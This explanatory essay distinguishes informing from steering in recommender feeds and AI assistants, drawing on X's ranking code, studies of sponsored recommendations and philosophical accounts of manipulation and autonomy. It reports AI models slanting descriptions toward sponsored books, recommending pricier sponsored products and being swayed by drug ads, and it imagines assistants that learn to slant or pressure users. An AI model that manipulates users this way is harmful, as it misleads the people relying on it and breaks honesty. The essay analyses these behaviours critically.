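# Distinguishing informing from steering users in recommender and assistant systems

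## What is the difference between informing a user and steering one?

Recommender systems and AI assistants now influence much of what people read, watch and buy. A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos or products, for each user. An assistant is a conversational AI system that answers questions, gives advice or acts for a user. Both affect what people believe and choose, either by informing them or by steering them.

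Informing means giving a user facts or reasons that bear on a choice and letting the user weigh them. Steering means shaping an output to move the user's belief or choice toward a particular outcome, whether or not the user benefits. A true fact can both inform and steer if someone chose it to push the user in a particular direction. Steering isn't wrong by definition. A navigation app steers drivers when it lists the route around a flooded road first, and most of them probably wouldn't object.

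### How the systems choose what to show

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy et al., 2022) describes a design that many recommenders share. The operator first removes items that break its rules. When a user opens the app, the software selects a few hundred to a few thousand items that might suit them, scores each one, and keeps the highest-scoring. Many systems then compare the remaining items with each other so that the user doesn't get ten posts on one topic. The score usually reflects predicted engagement, meaning behaviour such as clicks, replies and shares that operators take as a rough sign of value.

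The social network X has published much of its code, which makes its feed the easiest large one to examine. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces a single post through the 2025 version. The software gathers some 1,700 candidate posts from accounts the user follows and accounts they don't. It drops posts that are older than 48 hours or that the user has already seen. A model then predicts the probability of 15 kinds of engagement with each post, and a weighted sum of those predictions becomes the post's base score. If the post is a reply by someone the user doesn't follow, the default settings multiply that score by 0.75 twice, leaving about 56% of it. Finally, the software mixes the ranked posts with advertisements and suggested accounts.

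The documentation for the May 2026 release, by X (2026), gives the same kind of sum:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \, P(\text{action}_i)$$

Likes and reposts carry positive weights, and blocks, mutes and reports carry negative ones. Predictions of these actions come from data, but somebody at the company has to choose the weights. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) reports that in the version that X made public in 2023, a reply had a weight of 13.5 and a like 0.5. The weights X published in August 2026 cut the reply to 5.0.

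Changing the reply weight can reverse the order of two posts even when the posts and the user stay the same. Suppose a user has a 2% chance of replying to post A and a 10% chance of liking it, while for post B the chances are 0.5% and 40%. Suppose also that the like weight is 0.5 and no other actions count. With a reply weight of 13.5, A scores 0.32 and B about 0.27, so A ranks first. With a reply weight of 5.0, A scores 0.15 and B about 0.23, so B ranks first.

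An assistant built on a language model generates its answer piece by piece. Each piece depends on the model's training, the conversation so far, anything the system has fetched from a search or a catalogue, and instructions from the operator that the user normally doesn't see. Assistants that answer questions about products often contain a small recommender. For *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) built such a shopping assistant with a catalogue of 5,495 e-books. Their software converted each book's title, authors, genres and description into a list of numbers, converted the shopper's request in the same way, and ranked the books by how closely their lists matched the request's. A language model then presented recommendations in a carousel and discussed them with the shopper.

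An assistant has to select and order items, as a feed does, but it also has to describe them. When recommending books, it can give one a paragraph and another a line, or add a caveat to only one. A feed has less control over how items are described because most of the words come from whoever wrote the post, though it can still use labels and thumbnails.

### Persuading, nudging, manipulating, coercing

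Philosophers and psychologists have a set of older terms for the means by which influence works.

Rational persuasion openly changes someone's mind by offering reasons and evidence that the person can assess. A nudge changes how options are presented in a way that predictably shifts choices, without removing options or changing incentives. The standard example is a cafeteria manager who puts the healthier food at eye level. Coercion uses force or threats to remove options or make refusal unbearable. Manipulation is, roughly, influence that works through some fault in the target's deliberation and is neither coercion nor rational persuasion, but philosophers dispute whether its defining feature is hiddenness, trickery, pressure or something else.

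The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes one view that places forms of influence on a scale of pressure, with rational persuasion exerting none, coercion exerting the most, and manipulation in between. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) instead divides influence into coercion, exploitation and persuasion. It then divides persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation, and treats deception as a special case of manipulation. Other writers use "persuasion" only for the rational kind, so a finding that a model is "highly persuasive" means different things under the two usages.

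Nudges are hard to classify as either informing or steering. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) treats nudging as related to manipulation but distinct from it, because a nudge alters the setting in which a person chooses. Yet some nudges consist only of information. Nutrition labels, for example, are accurate, and they may also lead shoppers to choose food by health rather than taste. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises the worry that even a purely informational nudge might manipulate people through which information it presents.

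Rational persuasion both informs and steers, since the persuader offers reasons and hopes for a result. Nudges steer, and some also inform. Manipulation steers, sometimes with accurate information. Coercion steers too, but feeds and chatbots have few ways to threaten anyone, and El-Sayed and colleagues considered coercion by AI largely hypothetical when they wrote.

None of these terms implies that the person ends up better or worse off. Someone might use good reasons to persuade a babysitter to give a child a nutritious meal that contains an ingredient the child is allergic to, and a manipulator might trick a friend into seeing a doctor in time. Akbulut and colleagues therefore separate process harm, which comes from undermining a person's ability to deliberate, from outcome harm, which comes from what the person then believes or does. Defending steering on the grounds that users liked the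 result addresses only outcome harm.

### Ten books, two of them sponsored

A single example makes the differences easier to see. A person asks an assistant for a novel to take on a long train journey. Ten titles in the catalogue fit the request about equally well, and publishers have paid to promote two of them. The assistant could answer in any of these ways:

1. A plain list. All ten titles appear in alphabetical order, each with the one-line description from the catalogue.
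2. A sponsored-first list. The titles and descriptions are identical, but the two paid ones sit at the top.
3. A reasoned recommendation. The assistant picks one book, explains how it matches what the person asked for, mentions that the opening is slow, and names two alternatives.
4. A one-sided pitch. The paid titles get a warm paragraph each, with their prizes and their best reviews. The other eight get a flat sentence or a warning about their length. Every statement is true.
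5. A false claim of scarcity. The assistant announces that only three copies of a sponsored title remain at this price. The book is an e-book and cannot run out.

The plain list comes closest to pure informing. The sponsored-first list contains the same words and differs only in order, which makes it a nudge because all ten books are still available at the same prices. A "Sponsored" label would give the reader one more relevant fact, but it would not change any effect the order has.

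The reasoned recommendation steers more openly than either list, because it names a book and argues for it. Many people would want this kind of answer from a knowledgeable friend. Readers can compare the stated reasons with their own tastes and reject them. That makes it rational persuasion, provided that the stated reasons are the ones that produced the choice. If the assistant picked the book because of the payment and then found good arguments for it, the arguments may be sound, but the reader still lacks an important fact about why the book was chosen.

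A careful reader could verify every sentence of the one-sided pitch and still come away with a lopsided picture, because the problem is what the assistant left out about the other eight. Salvi and colleagues found something similar when they instructed models to promote sponsored books. On average, the models wrote 67 more words about a sponsored title than about an unsponsored one, and they attached caveats mainly to the unsponsored titles. The match isn't exact, because some statements in those conversations were false. Outright fabrication was rare, though, and appeared in descriptions of sponsored books only about 3 percentage points more often than in descriptions of the others. The scarcity claim is the simplest of the five to classify, because it is a lie that hurries the reader and counts as manipulation on nearly any account.

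If the publishers of two different titles had paid instead, the plain list and an honest reasoned recommendation would stay the same, but the sponsored-first list, the pitch and the scarcity claim would all switch to the new sponsors' books. This comparison separates answers shaped by the reader's request from answers shaped by payment. It doesn't separate informing from steering, because the reasoned recommendation also steers.

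The set-up is realistic, since advertising is moving into chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, according to The Media Online's *Advertising is coming to AI chatbots* (2026), and Salvi and colleagues likewise marked a fifth of their catalogue as sponsored. The example is mild in one respect, because the ten books suit the reader equally well and pushing two of them does little harm. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models in sharper conflicts between the user's interests and the sponsor's. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product at almost twice the price 83% of the time.

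### No answer is neutral, and some are still worse than others

Even the plain list isn't neutral, because its order favours some books. Alphabetical order favours authors called Adams over authors called Zola, sorting by price favours cheap books, and sorting by date favours new ones. Shuffling the list favours no book in the long run, but each shuffle still puts some book on top. If the assistant first asked the reader about mood, length or setting, its choice of question would shape what came next. Listing only three titles would shorten the answer but filter the reader's options much more.

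Recommenders face the same problem on a larger scale. Stray and colleagues point out that a rule against promoting false news doesn't determine which true stories to show. People who object to ranking by engagement still have to propose something else to rank by, because the software needs some objective.

Every output influences the user in some direction, but that does not make all influence equally acceptable. Listing books alphabetically affects which one a reader picks, but nobody chose that order to sell a particular book, and the reader can easily see the rule. When sponsored books come first, somebody has paid for the effect, and the reader may have no way of discovering the rule. The effects also differ in size, which researchers can measure.

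Experts disagree about where legitimate influence ends. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with guidance from more than 100 specialists, describes the line between manipulation and rational persuasion as contentious in practice. El-Sayed and colleagues defend the distinction in theory but find it hard to maintain in real conversations, which tend to mix the two. Their example is a fitness coach who cites sound evidence on the benefits of exercise and shames the client's body in the same session. Philosophers have also reached no consensus about which psychological mechanisms make a nudge manipulative. The disagreement is mostly about answers like the sponsored-first list and the one-sided pitch, which contain no false statement. Hardly anyone would defend the false scarcity claim or object to an honest, reasoned recommendation.

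### Choosing for oneself and deciding about someone else

In the book example, the person who reads the answer also reads the book, so if the assistant steers badly, the user has a dull train journey. Many systems advise people whose decisions affect someone else. For example, software may rate a loan applicant as high risk and suggest that the loan officer refuse the loan. The officer is the user, but the applicant goes without the loan and probably never sees the rating or the suggestion.

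What good informing has to achieve depends on whom the decision affects. Letting users weigh the information themselves protects a book buyer, who knows their own tastes and has every reason to care. When the user is a loan officer, it protects the applicant only if the officer does weigh the information. The applicant never sees the summary, so they can't correct it if it is one-sided.

The same pattern appears in medicine. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports a controlled test of 12 AI models on 33 clinical cases written by physicians. A clearly labelled drug advertisement raised the share of answers that chose the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%. The test did not measure what doctors did with the answers. Still, if a doctor followed such an answer, the patient would take the drug, and the label on the advertisement would not have helped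 them.

The law treats the settings differently. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, concerns decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. For the loan, it therefore matters a great deal whether the officer made the decision or merely passed on the software's. A reader who picks a novel from a list has made the choice, and the relevant rules mostly concern how the list influences it. The EU's Digital Services Act, for instance, requires platforms to disclose the main parameters of their recommenders in plain language.

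The same product can appear in either setting. Someone who asks an assistant which of ten loans to apply for is making their own choice, like the person asking for a novel, but with far more money at stake. Once the application reaches the bank, the bank makes a decision about them.

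## When does influence on a user count as manipulation?

Philosophers agree on many examples of manipulation but disagree about what makes them manipulative. The standard example is Iago, the villain of Shakespeare's *Othello*. He uses hints and a lost handkerchief to convince Othello, falsely, that his wife Desdemona has been unfaithful, and Othello kills her. Iago deceives Othello, hides his own purpose, inflames Othello's jealousy, and doesn't care whether Othello has any good reason to act as he does. For each of these features, some philosophers argue that it is what makes influence manipulative.

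The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation (2026 revision) separates two questions: which influences are manipulative, and when and why manipulation is wrong. Most philosophers try to say what manipulation is before they judge it, rather than defining it as wrongful influence. The reason is that people often say social media is bad because it manipulates its users, and, as Jongepier and Klenk point out in *Online manipulation* (2022), this explanation would lose much of its force if "manipulates" already meant "influences wrongly".

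### Getting around reason

An old definition of manipulation, as influence that bypasses the target's rational deliberation, leaves out most ordinary manipulation if taken literally. A salesman who exaggerates, for example, needs the customer to think about what he says. The definition best fits subliminal advertising as people imagine it, where a message too brief to notice makes someone buy a drink, though real subliminal advertising almost certainly never worked that well. A looser definition that covers every non-rational influence is far too broad, since it includes graphic warnings about smoking and wearing a suit to a job interview.

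Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, challenges a more careful version of this view, which holds that manipulation must either bypass or subvert the target's rational capacities. These are the abilities to revise beliefs logically, weigh options against one's own values, and act on the result. Bypassing is easy to rule out as a requirement, because a sceptical politician who quotes Scripture to win religious voters relies on them to draw an inference about him. "Subverting" is harder to define, and Gorin tries several readings of it.

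Officials who frighten the public into accepting a bill subvert people's reason by stirring up a state of mind that interferes with it. Gorin argues that reason can also be subverted without stirring up such a state. In his example, a doctor wants a ninety-year-old patient to give up a treatment, so he tells her, truthfully, that 10% of patients don't survive it, instead of telling her that 90% do. She refuses a treatment that she would otherwise have demanded, because the doctor exploited a quirk that was already in her thinking.

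Gorin argues that manipulation need not stop a person's reason from serving his own ends. In his example, a man stands to inherit from his cousin, who is convinced that life without God isn't worth living. The man shows the cousin the best arguments for atheism, intending him to take his own life. The cousin reasons carefully and acts on his own values. Someone who thinks manipulation subverts reason could reply that reason is supposed to track the reasons there really are, and that the cousin had no good reason to die.

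Gorin offers two counterexamples to this last version, in both of which the target does well by any standard. In one, somebody plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months' time, and gives you sensible advice and sound arguments so that you will trust them. They then have to leave the country and never tell the lie. In the other, a presidential candidate who cares only about global warming adopts whatever other policies poll well, argues for them persuasively, and wins. Gorin stipulates that the popular policies were also the right ones. The people in both cases acted on good reasons, but Gorin thinks they were still manipulated, since a manipulator uses whatever works, and giving people good reasons often does.

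One could object that in the first case only the lie would have been manipulative, and it was never told. The candidate's case is harder to dismiss because her plan succeeded. An operator could follow the same pattern by having an assistant give excellent advice on cheap purchases so that users would trust it on an expensive one, and no single piece of the early advice would look suspicious.

Some recent accounts still define manipulation in terms of reason, but don't require that it bypass reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Massimo Renzo holds that manipulators exploit people's ability to respond to reasons, getting them to do the wrong thing, or the right thing for the wrong reason. The main problem the entry raises for such accounts is that "reasons" can mean the reasons a person believes they have, the reasons they actually have, or moral reasons, and what counts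 as manipulation depends on which meaning is used.

### Hiding the influence

Both of Gorin's manipulators conceal a plan, which might suggest that concealment is what makes their influence manipulative. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The definition fits online platforms well, since they may know a great deal about users who know little about them. It also distinguishes manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which work only if the target notices the argument or the threat.

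But a lot of manipulation is done openly. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, borrows a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill in which a father tells his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. She feels so guilty that she cancels, even though she may know exactly what he is doing. In Klenk's online case, a woman who works in digital marketing notices more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows why they appear and who profits, but she begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

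According to Werner's (2024) summary in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, Susser and colleagues reply that open influence of this kind is either coercion or persuasion, perhaps by bad reasons. The reply is consistent, but it implies either that a guilt trip is persuasion or that an advertisement for a pram is coercion, and neither sounds right.

Klenk also objects that if the hiding has to succeed, a customer who sees through a car salesman's appeal to pride prevents any manipulation, so whether the salesman behaved manipulatively depends on how alert the customer was. Klenk fears that this would encourage governments to train the public to spot tricks when they should be restraining the people who use them. This seems weaker than his objection about guilt trips. "Manipulate" can describe a success, as "kill" does, and the salesman has still tried to manipulate the customer,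 just as a marksman who misses has still tried to kill someone.

Giving up hiddenness has a price, which Klenk admits. If manipulation can be open, something else has to distinguish it from coercion.

### Tricking people and pressing them

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, describes belief, desire and emotion as three levers inside a person, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the ones relevant to their decision. Desires should match what the person thinks there is most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. Someone acts manipulatively when they try to move another person's levers away from these settings.

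This explains Iago well, since he tampers with all three. It also explains how someone can manipulate with a true statement. A red herring may be accurate, but someone who raises it to distract from relevant facts is still misleading the listener. The same is true of deliberate omissions, such as when a charity doesn't mention how much of each donation pays for salaries and fund-raising.

Noggle judges influence by the settings the influencer believes are ideal, just as a statement is a lie if the speaker thinks it is false, even if it turns out to be true. Someone who vividly describes starving children because they think you are giving those children too little weight is not manipulating you. The same description would be manipulation if they thought the children were irrelevant to your decision and wanted to distract you.

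Noggle's definition has awkward results when people deceive themselves. Noggle accepts that an advertiser who sincerely believes in the advertisement isn't manipulating anyone, although the advertiser may be doing something else wrong. Werner gives a more extreme example, Egon, who is sincerely convinced that the ideal state for other people is whatever serves Egon. Under Noggle's definition, Egon can lie, flatter and bully without manipulating anyone. Few companies are this extreme, but one that had convinced itself that more time in its app is good for everybody would also be partly shielded from the charge of manipulation.

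Another gap concerns pressure. In a case from Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation*, a husband who cooks badly tells his wife that he will hurt himself if she doesn't eat his food. She may be right to believe him and right to be afraid, so it is hard to identify a faulty belief, desire or emotion that he has caused.

Some manipulation works by pressure. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, who gave one of the earliest analyses in their 1986 book on informed consent, describe a doctor who makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best course, but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor, who has used neither argument nor force. An assistant that pleaded with a lonely user not to end the conversation would be doing something similar. Pressure isn't a complete definition of manipulation, though, because it leaves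 out Iago, who gets what he wants by misdirection. Most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against treating it as a full theory.

### Not caring whether people see reasons

Klenk proposes a definition meant to cover tricks and pressure together. A manipulator

- aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and
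- disregards whether that method reveals to them any reasons they may have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

Klenk models manipulation on what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit. Unlike a liar, who cares about the truth enough to avoid it, a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. Likewise, Klenk's manipulator may use good reasons, bad ones or none, depending on what gets results. This account covers the nagging teenager, the husband, Iago and Gorin's candidate. It also distinguishes manipulation from coercion, because a coercer relies on the victim seeing a very good reason to comply.

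The carelessness has to concern the method of influence. In Klenk's example, a marketer who puts up a poster listing the real benefits of a medicine does not have to care about the wider goals of everyone who walks past to avoid manipulating them. A marketer who tests fifty posters and keeps the one that sells most, without asking why it works, looks much more like a manipulator. Many companies choose their web pages in roughly this way, so the definition covers much ordinary business practice.

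Klenk's account may count too much as manipulation. Parents who distract a toddler from a tantrum don't give reasons, and neither do people who flirt. Klenk accepts that both often manipulate but holds that they often do nothing wrong. A candidate who wears a suit to a job interview is a harder case, because they wear it for its effect and few people would call that manipulation in any sense. Jongepier and Klenk concede that an account of this type may stray too far from how people normally use the word.

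### Combining the accounts, or giving up on one

The simplest response to these counterexamples is to join two accounts with an "or". Joel Rudinow did this in 1978, defining manipulation as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. This covers more cases but doesn't explain why both count as manipulation. Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation mixes deception with coercion, which fits many real cases but misses those that involve only one of the two. In 2025 Noggle proposed that tricks and pressure both induce mistakes. Tricks induce faulty beliefs or feelings, and pressure induces people to act against their own better judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether pressure works this way. Klenk's example of the husband is a problem for Noggle's account, since eating one bad lunch to keep someone from hurting himself may be sensible rather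 than a mistake.

Others doubt that any definition will work. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that no feature on the usual list is either necessary or sufficient for manipulation. Shlomo Cohen, in a 2025 book, treats manipulation as a matter of degree with no sharp border. On this view, an influence is more manipulative the more it resembles operating a person like a machine, for example by exploiting vulnerabilities or concealing how it works. Barnhill advises identifying the specific feature that prompted the complaint and asking whether that feature is objectionable. Cass Sunstein thinks an approximate definition is good enough for a legal right against manipulation.

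Jongepier and Klenk suggest that manipulation can be studied without a precise definition, borrowing a comparison with mountains, which geologists study even though nobody has defined them precisely. Barnhill's approach has a clear advantage for someone auditing an assistant, because engineers can check and fix a finding such as "it attaches caveats only to unsponsored books" whether or not philosophers agree on what "manipulation" means.

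### The five book answers again

The example of the ten novels for the train journey shows where the definitions differ. None of these philosophers discusses it, so the verdicts come from applying their definitions. The verdicts depend on the assumption that the operator chose each sponsored answer to sell the sponsored books and did not label those books as sponsored.

| Answer | Bypassing or subverting reason | Hidden influence | Trickery | Pressure | Carelessness about reasons |
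|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list | No | No | No | No | No |
| Sponsored-first list | Arguably | Yes | Depends on the operator's beliefs | No | Yes |
| Reasoned recommendation | No | No | No | No | No |
| One-sided pitch | Yes, on a broad reading of "subvert" | Yes, if readers can't easily detect the slant | Yes, unless the operator believes it | No | Yes |
| False scarcity claim | Yes, on a broad reading of "subvert" | Yes | Yes | Yes, mildly | Yes |

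The accounts disagree most about the sponsored-first list. Readers still think about the titles, so the order doesn't bypass their reasoning entirely, but it may change what they choose without giving them a reason to choose it. Noggle's answer depends on whether the operator wants the top two books to get more attention than it thinks they deserve. An operator that believes all ten are equally good might say that readers lose nothing by starting with those two.

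Adding a "Sponsored" label changes whether the ranking counts as manipulation only if manipulation is defined as hidden influence, and only if readers notice the label and understand how sponsorship affects the order. Under Klenk's definition, the label makes no difference, because the operator still chose the order to sell books and would have done so whether or not it helped anyone choose. A company that defends its labels and a critic who objects to paid ranking may therefore be using different definitions of manipulation.

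The reasoned recommendation largely avoids the charge of manipulation because the assistant in the example gives its real reasons in order to help. If it had chosen the book because of a payment instead, the accounts would disagree. Sound arguments for the book would still engage the reader's reason, so the recommendation would not be manipulative under the bypassing account. It would be manipulative under the hidden-influence account because the payment was concealed, and under Klenk's definition because the arguments were chosen for their sales value. Gorin's example of the candidate raises the same disagreement.

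### When nobody intended it

Suppose no one at the bookshop asked for slanted descriptions. The company trained its assistant to sell books, and the assistant learned to slant its descriptions because that sold more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar algorithm, which tries variations of an interface and keeps those that increase some target behaviour. It could easily end up with features that we would call manipulative if a person had picked them.

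Jongepier and Klenk distinguish two requirements that a theory of manipulation might impose. The general requirement is that a manipulator must be able to form intentions, and the specific one is that it must intend something in particular, such as making the target violate a norm. Noggle's 1996 account includes both. On that account, nobody has acted manipulatively if the software has no view of what its readers ought to believe and the company never meant to mislead them. Some versions of the pressure account also describe manipulation as deliberate, calculated pressure, which rules out a system that calculates without intending anything.

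The accounts based on reason could drop the requirement of intention, since a process can impair someone's thinking whoever or whatever started it. But then the plain alphabetical list would look manipulative too, because it also influences readers through the position of its items. The hidden-influence definition works better here because it depends on what the target can notice, and readers can notice alphabetical order. It can also cover the slanted assistant even if nobody planned the slant.

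Carelessness is easier to find in a company than malice. Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator need only aim to get their way and be reckless about how they do it, and may be unaware of that aim. A bookshop that rewards sales and never checks how its assistant makes them fits this description fairly well. It is less clear whether the software itself manipulates, because Klenk's definition requires an aim and philosophers disagree about whether pursuing a training objective counts as having one. Some prefer to say that such systems exert "manipulation-like" influence, or manipulate only in a loose sense.

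Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, starts instead from the person being influenced, and argues that someone's behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it in the right way. If an android had played Iago's part, Othello's belief would be just as tainted, whatever was going on inside the android. Technology without intentions can therefore leave people manipulated. But applying this account requires knowing what counts as an injustice, and the bookshop and its critics disagree largely about whether a reader is owed balanced descriptions of ten novels.

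### What makes it wrong

Harmful outcomes can't be the whole explanation of why manipulation is wrong, though they are the most obvious one. People can lose money, vote for the wrong candidate or stay with someone who hurts them. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which manipulation helps. Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into sticking to her decision. She is better off, and the friend was probably right to do it, yet it still seems that honest help would have been preferable.

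The remaining kind of harm is process harm, the damage done to the person's own deciding. Susser and colleagues draw nearly the same line when they separate the economic losses that online manipulation can cause from what they consider the deeper harm, to autonomy. Tonya's case is also a problem here, because her friend was protecting a choice she had made autonomously. A defender can say that the friend interfered with her autonomy for an evening to protect it for years. Sarah Buss raises a more general doubt. She argues that manipulated people still make their own choices, and that an autonomous person wouldn't want a life without any manipulation, since it is so common in courtship.

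Other philosophers think manipulation is wrong because of the manipulator's attitude. Noggle argues that leading people away from true beliefs and fitting emotions fails to respect them as rational and moral agents. Renzo thinks that manipulators use a person's own reasoning as a tool for someone else's ends. That explains why you would resent discovering that two months of excellent advice had been groundwork for a lie, even though you had lost nothing and reasoned well throughout. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is not wrong in itself, but only when it infringes some other right. Her view works well for the false scarcity claim, which is a plain lie, and less obviously for a slanted but accurate pitch.

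Hardly anyone thinks manipulation is wrong whatever the stakes. Most people would want an interrogator to manipulate a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is, if that would work. A common position is that manipulation always counts against an act but that other considerations can outweigh it. Baron holds a milder view, that some manipulation, such as a feint in sport, isn't wrong at all, and the rest is wrong unless something outweighs it. Cohen goes further and denies that manipulation is typically bad, because he considers much of the small talk and tact that social life depends on to be manipulation.

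A failed attempt to manipulate may cause neither process harm nor outcome harm, as when a reader dismisses the scarcity claim and buys something else. The operator has still wronged that reader on Noggle's account, because Noggle condemns the attempt itself.

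## Do rankings, defaults and framings respect a user's autonomy?

Definitions of manipulation disagree about a bookshop assistant that lists sponsored novels first, because it tells no lies and leaves every book available. Cafeteria counters, pension forms and doctors' explanations raise the same difficulty. Most of the argument about them concerns autonomy, a person's capacity to choose by reasons and values they would endorse on reflection.

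The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein set off much of the argument over whether such designs respect autonomy with their 2008 book *Nudge*. They call the setting in which someone chooses "choice architecture". A nudge, such as putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria, changes that setting without taking any option away, and it must be easy to avoid.

Defaults are the clearest example of how a system can influence people's choices without changing their options. An employer can enrol all new staff in a pension plan and let them leave, or leave them out and let them join. Koralus (2025) explains in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* that more people end up in the plan when enrolment is the default. Ordering works similarly. Someone using a search engine could in theory look through hundreds of thousands of results, but Yeung (2016) points out in *‘Hypernudge’*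 that most people look only at the first page or two.

The usual example of framing is the choice Gorin's doctor faced between telling a patient the survival rate and telling them the death rate. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* (Gigerenzer, 2015) describes a review of 40 framing studies, which found that people were more likely to agree to surgery when they heard the survival rate. But the review found no such effect for medication or immunisation, and none in studies of real rather than hypothetical decisions.

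Thaler and Sunstein recommend nudges that leave people better off by their own judgment, and some philosophers make that aim part of the definition. Under that definition, a feed ranked for advertising revenue would not be a nudge. Yeung uses the word more broadly, for any such influence in a direction the designer prefers. The broader use suits recommender systems better, because putting an item first on a list affects readers in the same way no matter who profits.

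### What autonomy requires

Philosophers agree that brainwashing and addiction threaten autonomy but disagree about why, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002). Their explanations lead to different conclusions about whether the same feed respects a user's autonomy.

One group of accounts holds that people act autonomously when they endorse what moves them to act. For Harry Frankfurt, endorsement depends on desires about one's desires, such as wanting not to want a cigarette, and for Gary Watson it depends on judgements about what is worth doing. On these accounts, an addict who has no objection to his addiction is autonomous even if he could never stop, but one who would rather resist the drug isn't. Likewise, someone who watches short videos for an hour while wishing they would stop isn't acting autonomously, though they would be if they were content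 to keep watching. A person who takes an assistant's first suggestion acts autonomously if they are happy to rely on it for that kind of decision, as many people would be when choosing a restaurant and fewer when choosing a mortgage.

Other philosophers, including John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, require responsiveness to reasons, meaning that a person's motives, or the processes behind them, can respond to a wide enough range of reasons for and against acting. The test for a feed is whether the user would skip the top post if it were dull, and for an assistant, whether a traveller would turn down the first hotel it suggested if that hotel were next to a motorway. Taking the first suggestion out of habit can pass this test if a good reason would break the habit. But people can respond only to reasons they know about, so a traveller who never sees the price of the second hotel can't take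 it into account, however alert they are.

Neither of these accounts requires us to ask where a preference came from, which seems a mistake to anyone worried about indoctrination. Someone whose upbringing took away the ability to question their beliefs might endorse everything they do. John Christman and Alfred Mele therefore emphasise the capacity to examine and revise one's own motives, which leads to the question of what shaped the person's reasoning. A related test is whether people would accept the way they came to want something if they knew about it.

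Even when users are content with a preference, a critic can object to how it formed. Suppose someone loves angry political videos and endorses loving them, but the taste grew over two years of ranking designed to keep them watching. The preference passes the endorsement test but may fail a test based on its history. Experiments would have to establish whether rankings change tastes that much. An assistant can influence users before they have any preference at all. Koralus notes that people partly discover what they value by making decisions, so an assistant that helps with enough decisions might come to shape the standards by which users judge its help.

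A company that asks users whether they are happy with their feed is in effect applying the endorsement test. It's the easiest of these tests to run, but a system could pass it by changing what users are happy with.

### The charge that nudges bypass reasoning

The best-known objection to nudging fits the reasons-based view of autonomy most closely. Spelled out, it runs:

1. People govern themselves by responding to reasons.
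2. An influence that changes what people do without engaging that capacity weakens their control over the choice and fails to treat them as rational agents.
3. Nudges work through position, wording and pre-ticked boxes, which are not reasons to choose anything.
4. The mental processes that react to such features are automatic shortcuts, not reasoning.
5. So nudges bypass reasoning, and this counts against them even when they do people good.

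In *Nudges in a post-truth world*, Levy (2017) explains that the second premise is appealing because people owe each other a kind of respect that they show by offering reasons, and because receiving reasons gives people practice in assessing them.

Elections illustrate the third premise. Australians must vote and number every candidate, and some number them from top to bottom. One estimate puts this "donkey vote" at 0.7% of votes, enough to decide some seats. Officials draw the order by lot, so a candidate's position on the ballot is no evidence of merit.

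Thaler and Sunstein accept part of this argument. They call people "somewhat mindless, passive decision makers" and reply that, since something will always influence such people, the influence may as well be helpful.

The term "bypassing" also covers two complaints that Douglas's *If Nudges Treat Their Targets as Rational Agents, Nonconsensual Neurointerventions Can Too* distinguishes. A nudge may harness irrationality, by working through a process that is already irrational, or subvert rationality, by making the person think less well than they otherwise would. For example, some readers always buy the top book on a list, whether the order is alphabetical or paid for. A publisher who pays for the top place harnesses that habit without making those readers any less rational. This is not a complete defence of the publisher, but it means a critic has to say which complaint applies.

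### Levy's reply: a nudge can be a reason

Levy rejects the fourth premise. His 2017 paper defends only "nudges to reason", which make people more responsive to good evidence. People often dismiss a correction that comes from their political opponents. But when Republicans corrected myths about President Obama's health-care reform, which their party opposed, the corrections worked on liberals and conservatives alike. Levy argues that choosing a Republican to deliver the correction isn't a trick, because a person who admits something that hurts their own side is a better witness than a person whom it helps. Listeners who give such a witness more weight are reasoning well, even if they don't notice they are doing it.

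Levy (2019), in *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink*, extends the defence to nudges in general, arguing that people tend to read a default as an implicit recommendation and that it is reasonable to follow recommendations from those who probably know more. In one experiment, 54% of lung specialists ordered a CT scan for a patient described to them. When others read that an emergency doctor had already ordered the scan, 71% let it go ahead. The researchers called this a bias because they thought only the clinical facts should matter. Levy replies that another doctor's opinion is evidence about what those facts call for.

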